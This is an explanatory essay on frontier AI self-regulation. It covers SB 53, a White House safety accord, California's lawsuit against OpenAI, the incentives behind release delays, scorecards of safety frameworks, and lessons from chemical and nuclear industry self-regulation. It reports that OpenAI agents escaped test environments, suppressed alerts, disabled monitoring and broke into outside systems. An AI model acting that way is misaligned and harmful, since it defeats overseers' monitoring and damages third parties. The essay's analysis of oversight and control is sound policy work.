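SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Europe's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

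SB 53 does not name outside evaluators as recipients. This gap became important after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account.

Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, other employees may decide to say less. Apollo's terms add to the problem, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager can still go to the attorney general, but that is a drastic step for someone who only suspects that a test was careless. A small amendment adding qualified evaluators to the protected recipients would help.

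### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports.

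The design closely resembles the three lines that banks use, plus an outsider. But the accord is, in Trump's phrase, "morally binding", not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, names no supervising agency, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Trump also created a federal task force on the subject, which is due to report around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

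So far the accord has mainly produced deadlines. Officials met the signatories in early December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

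This order is awkward because the auditors could start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The accord may still help at companies with weaker arrangements than OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board committees for safety and had begun to admit evaluators.

### California's case against OpenAI

In the main enforcement action so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI's company and the nonprofit Foundation that controls it on 16 November. He alleged unfair competition and a public nuisance, claims that rest on much older law and not on rules written for AI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

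Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The other laboratories' problems may be a reason to sue them too, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people.

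The penalties are small if the court counts violations by incident. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents would cost $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counts every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct and change its practices.

The case may affect how much other developers disclose. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own announcement that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less, but the case also relies on the gap between 80 incidents and 27, and disclosing all 80 would have made OpenAI harder to accuse of hiding them.

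### When the law enforces a company's own rules

Under SB 53 the company writes the rules and the state enforces them, which scholars of regulation call enforced self-regulation. The case for it is that developers understand their models better than legislators do and can revise a framework within weeks. If California had written detailed tests for dangerous cyber ability into law in 2025, it might have chosen benchmarks that were too easy for models by the time Astra appeared. Legal force also corrects the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which a company could break with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

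The objection is that a company can avoid trouble by promising less. If a developer promises outside testers 60 days with every new model and gives them 50, it has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. If another promises "appropriate" testing and gives them 10 days, it has complied, so a lawyer would advise either company to make the vaguer promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their compliance documents separate from their main safety frameworks. There are innocent reasons for this, such as different legal definitions in California and Europe. But keeping them separate also lets a company publish demanding goals without risking a fine under SB 53 whenever it misses one.

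SB 53 does set a minimum for what a company must promise. It lists the subjects that every framework must cover, and publication lets customers and journalists compare developers. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company would be embarrassed to publish an empty framework, but it can still satisfy these provisions with a vague one.

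Legislators could let developers keep choosing their own capability tests but require all of them, at a minimum, to monitor agents that might reach the internet, give evaluators a fixed period with each model, and report every escape from a test environment. A company could not avoid those duties by rewording its policy. If Bonta wins the orders he has requested, a San Francisco judge may impose similar duties on OpenAI before any legislature imposes them on the whole industry.

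## Does self-regulation restrain a company when restraint is costly?

Self-regulation means that a company or industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Critics' main objection to self-regulation by frontier developers is that one company controls so many of the steps. The developer writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and chooses the safeguard, and it can rewrite the rule if it dislikes the likely outcome. It also usually earns more by releasing a model than by holding it back. Each judgement is therefore likely to favour release slightly, and because each step builds on the earlier ones, nothing inside the process corrects the bias.

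This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that a developer makes five judgements, each of which understates the danger by a factor of 1.3: it sets a threshold too high, its tests miss some of the model's ability, its staff read a borderline result generously, it overrates its filters, and it later loosens the rule. Honest people could disagree about any one of these, but together they understate the danger by a factor of about 3.7 (1.3⁵). An outside reviewer who checked only the tests would find a fairly small error and might reasonably let it pass.

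The objection is weaker if some judgements err toward caution. A developer that deliberately overstates the danger fourfold at one step cancels all five errors. Developers are sometimes cautious, as OpenAI was when it chose the stricter cyber label for Astra. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how much a company is willing to give up for caution.

### What a delay is worth to the company

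A company that cares only about its own money will delay a release if:

probability of harm × size of harm × company's share of the harm > cost of delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two more months of safety work would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, and the delay would cost the company $300 million. Most people would want the company to wait. But if it is worth $1 trillion, it can lose at most a tenth of the catastrophe's total cost. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it releases the model.

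The same company would still accept a delay of up to 20 days for the same reduction in risk, because each day costs it about $5 million. With numbers like these, self-interest alone could explain the pauses of 11 days and two weeks that OpenAI announced in 2026.

Even a strong incentive to wait can fail if a company's judgement of the risk is biased. A company that had to pay for the whole catastrophe should wait, but if it underestimated the danger by a factor of 3.7, it would put the expected harm at about $270 million and release the model.

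Liability is of limited help because the example already assumes that the company loses everything it has in a catastrophe, and suing a bankrupt company for the other $9 trillion would achieve nothing. A penalty for taking the risk works better, since the company pays it whether or not a catastrophe follows. In this example, a fine of just over $200 million for skipping the safety work would be enough, which is about 200 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

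Concern for its reputation restrains a company mainly through the risk of smaller failures. If releasing the model early also carried a 5% chance of an embarrassing incident that cut the company's value by $5 billion, that would add $250 million to its expected loss, and the company would wait. OpenAI was much more willing to stop once its agents had a known victim, which fits this explanation. But reputation gives little protection against a danger that produces no small incidents first.

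A trust gives part of the decision to people who lose no money by waiting. Trustees who counted everyone's losses equally would choose the delay, though they would need to get directors to impose it. But as with Ben & Jerry's, investors have the most reason to resist such overseers when restraint is expensive.

A mission-driven chief executive doesn't have to value public losses as highly as the company's own to choose to wait. Waiting would leave the company an expected $200 million worse off but spare the public $900 million in expected harm. A leader who values a dollar of public loss at at least about 22 cents of the company's money will therefore wait.

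All of this is harder if a rival will not stop. Suppose the delay now costs the company $900 million because customers leave. The delay also prevents less harm, because people who would have misused the company's model can use the rival's. If it prevents only a fifth of the expected harm, its benefit to the world falls to $200 million. The fine would then have to exceed $800 million, and even a leader who gave full weight to strangers' losses might not delay.

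Anthropic's main justification for dropping its pause pledge has this form, and GovAI describes it as a collective action problem. But the reasoning has a gap, because most of the extra $600 million is revenue that moves to the rival, which hurts the company but is hardly a loss to the world. A leader who counts it in full must believe that the company will do more good with the money than the rival would. Anthropic may be right about itself, but this is a very convenient belief that every developer can hold.

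If a rule stopped both companies, neither would lose customers to the other. Each would again pay about $300 million, and together they would prevent the whole $1 billion of expected harm. Both the careful company and the public would gain from such a rule, but neither company can impose it on the other.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Outsiders cannot see how a company weighs these costs, so they have mostly graded its published promises and practices. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the area concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

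The Future of Life Institute wrote in its full report that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

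The grades depend on public material, a voluntary company survey and who is grading. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which has publicly criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It counted only the frameworks themselves, whereas its first ratings, in 2024, had counted everything a company published. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it published its reasons for all 780 scores.

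The table shows the five companies that both organisations scored.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | 16% |

Of the twelve companies SaferAI rated, ten scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The frameworks therefore describe how a company makes a decision much more clearly than the level of risk at which it should stop. All twelve also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

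METR used a more lenient method in December 2025, when it checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements. It found some form of accountability in every framework, whereas SaferAI's median score for risk governance was 20%. Both results can be right, since METR recorded whether an element was present and SaferAI judged how fully the company had committed to it. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight frameworks, including that of Anthropic, which dropped its pause pledge about two months later.

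SaferAI's scores also predate that change, and its researchers acknowledge other limits. A company can score well by setting a threshold so high that no model ever reaches it, or by making promises it does not keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. The Emirati company G42 came third overall, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Companies outside the leading five also had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may be more careful, but promising to stop at a dangerous threshold requires little sacrifice from a company whose models are nowhere near it.

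Good marks are therefore weak evidence that a company restrains itself. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, but in 2026 both ran tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

The research on bank risk officers is about how much one official can do inside a company. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators provide evidence on companies regulating themselves as a group. In a chapter for the National Academies, Jennifer Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

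In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The US industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limit on pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after the programme began, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

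King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American factories have had to report to the government since 1987, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each factory's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

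The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their sectors. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. That comparison has limited statistical power because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

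The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so anyone looking only at members could easily have credited the programme with the improvement. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The study has limits. The codes cover more than emissions, and members may have done better on worker safety or accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The statistical models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

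The most likely explanation for the disappointing result is that a company could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the harm often falls on the whole industry when self-regulation fails. Each company bears only a small share of that harm, just as the AI developer in the example bears only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe.

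The chemical industry later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, outside measurement improved the programme. The researchers could measure it only because the government had forced factories to disclose their emissions.

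Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in detail in 1994 and, according to King and Lenox, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But his study covered only one industry and had no comparison group, and serious nuclear accidents are so rare that several years without one are weak evidence that INPO reduced the risk.

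INPO also had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer companies to manage, government regulation had reduced competition between them, and it could turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its private assessments, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

King later summarised the research and concluded that the programmes that work tend to face outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also tend to have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can agree on new rules. The table compares frontier AI with the two older industries on the conditions that seem to matter most.

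| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 180 members | Fewer | A handful |
| Limited competition | No | Yes, because of regulation | No |
| An outsider who can punish | None in the programme | A regulator that could shut a plant | The European Commission, for models on the European market; California, mostly through small fines |
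| An outsider who can check | None required, though emissions were public | The regulator, through its own inspections | Mainly evaluators whom the company invites |

Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but they compete as much as companies in an ordinary industry. In the example above, a company loses less by waiting when competition is limited, and loses more by carrying on when it could be shut down, so it makes sense that INPO did better than Responsible Care. Chemical companies also had to report their pollution each year, even if they neglected their codes. AI developers have no similar measure, and one that takes a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe will usually have nothing bad to report.

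### What defenders of self-regulation reply

Developers have the expertise and can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. These are good reasons for companies to run the tests and be able to stop at once, but they don't justify letting companies decide how much risk the public should bear. INPO's experts also worked for the nuclear industry, but a regulator could act on what they found.

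Defenders also point out that written rules bind a company's staff and give critics a standard to judge the company by. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is much more likely to win the argument if a published rule supports the delay. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published it, and METR's *Published company policies* collects such documents to make them easier to compare and critique. But companies revise their rules, and METR's list includes five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone.

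SaferAI's researchers suggest that a framework can help a company learn to manage risk and let outsiders hold it to account. They found current frameworks better suited to learning. Vague and frequently revised rules are reasonable for a company that is still learning, but they give outsiders little to enforce.

The best reply from defenders of self-regulation is that voluntary practice has become law, and a law can bind a competitor that refuses to pause. Europe's code of practice goes further than most companies did voluntarily. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But California has so far made publishing a framework a legal duty without adding a duty to pause.
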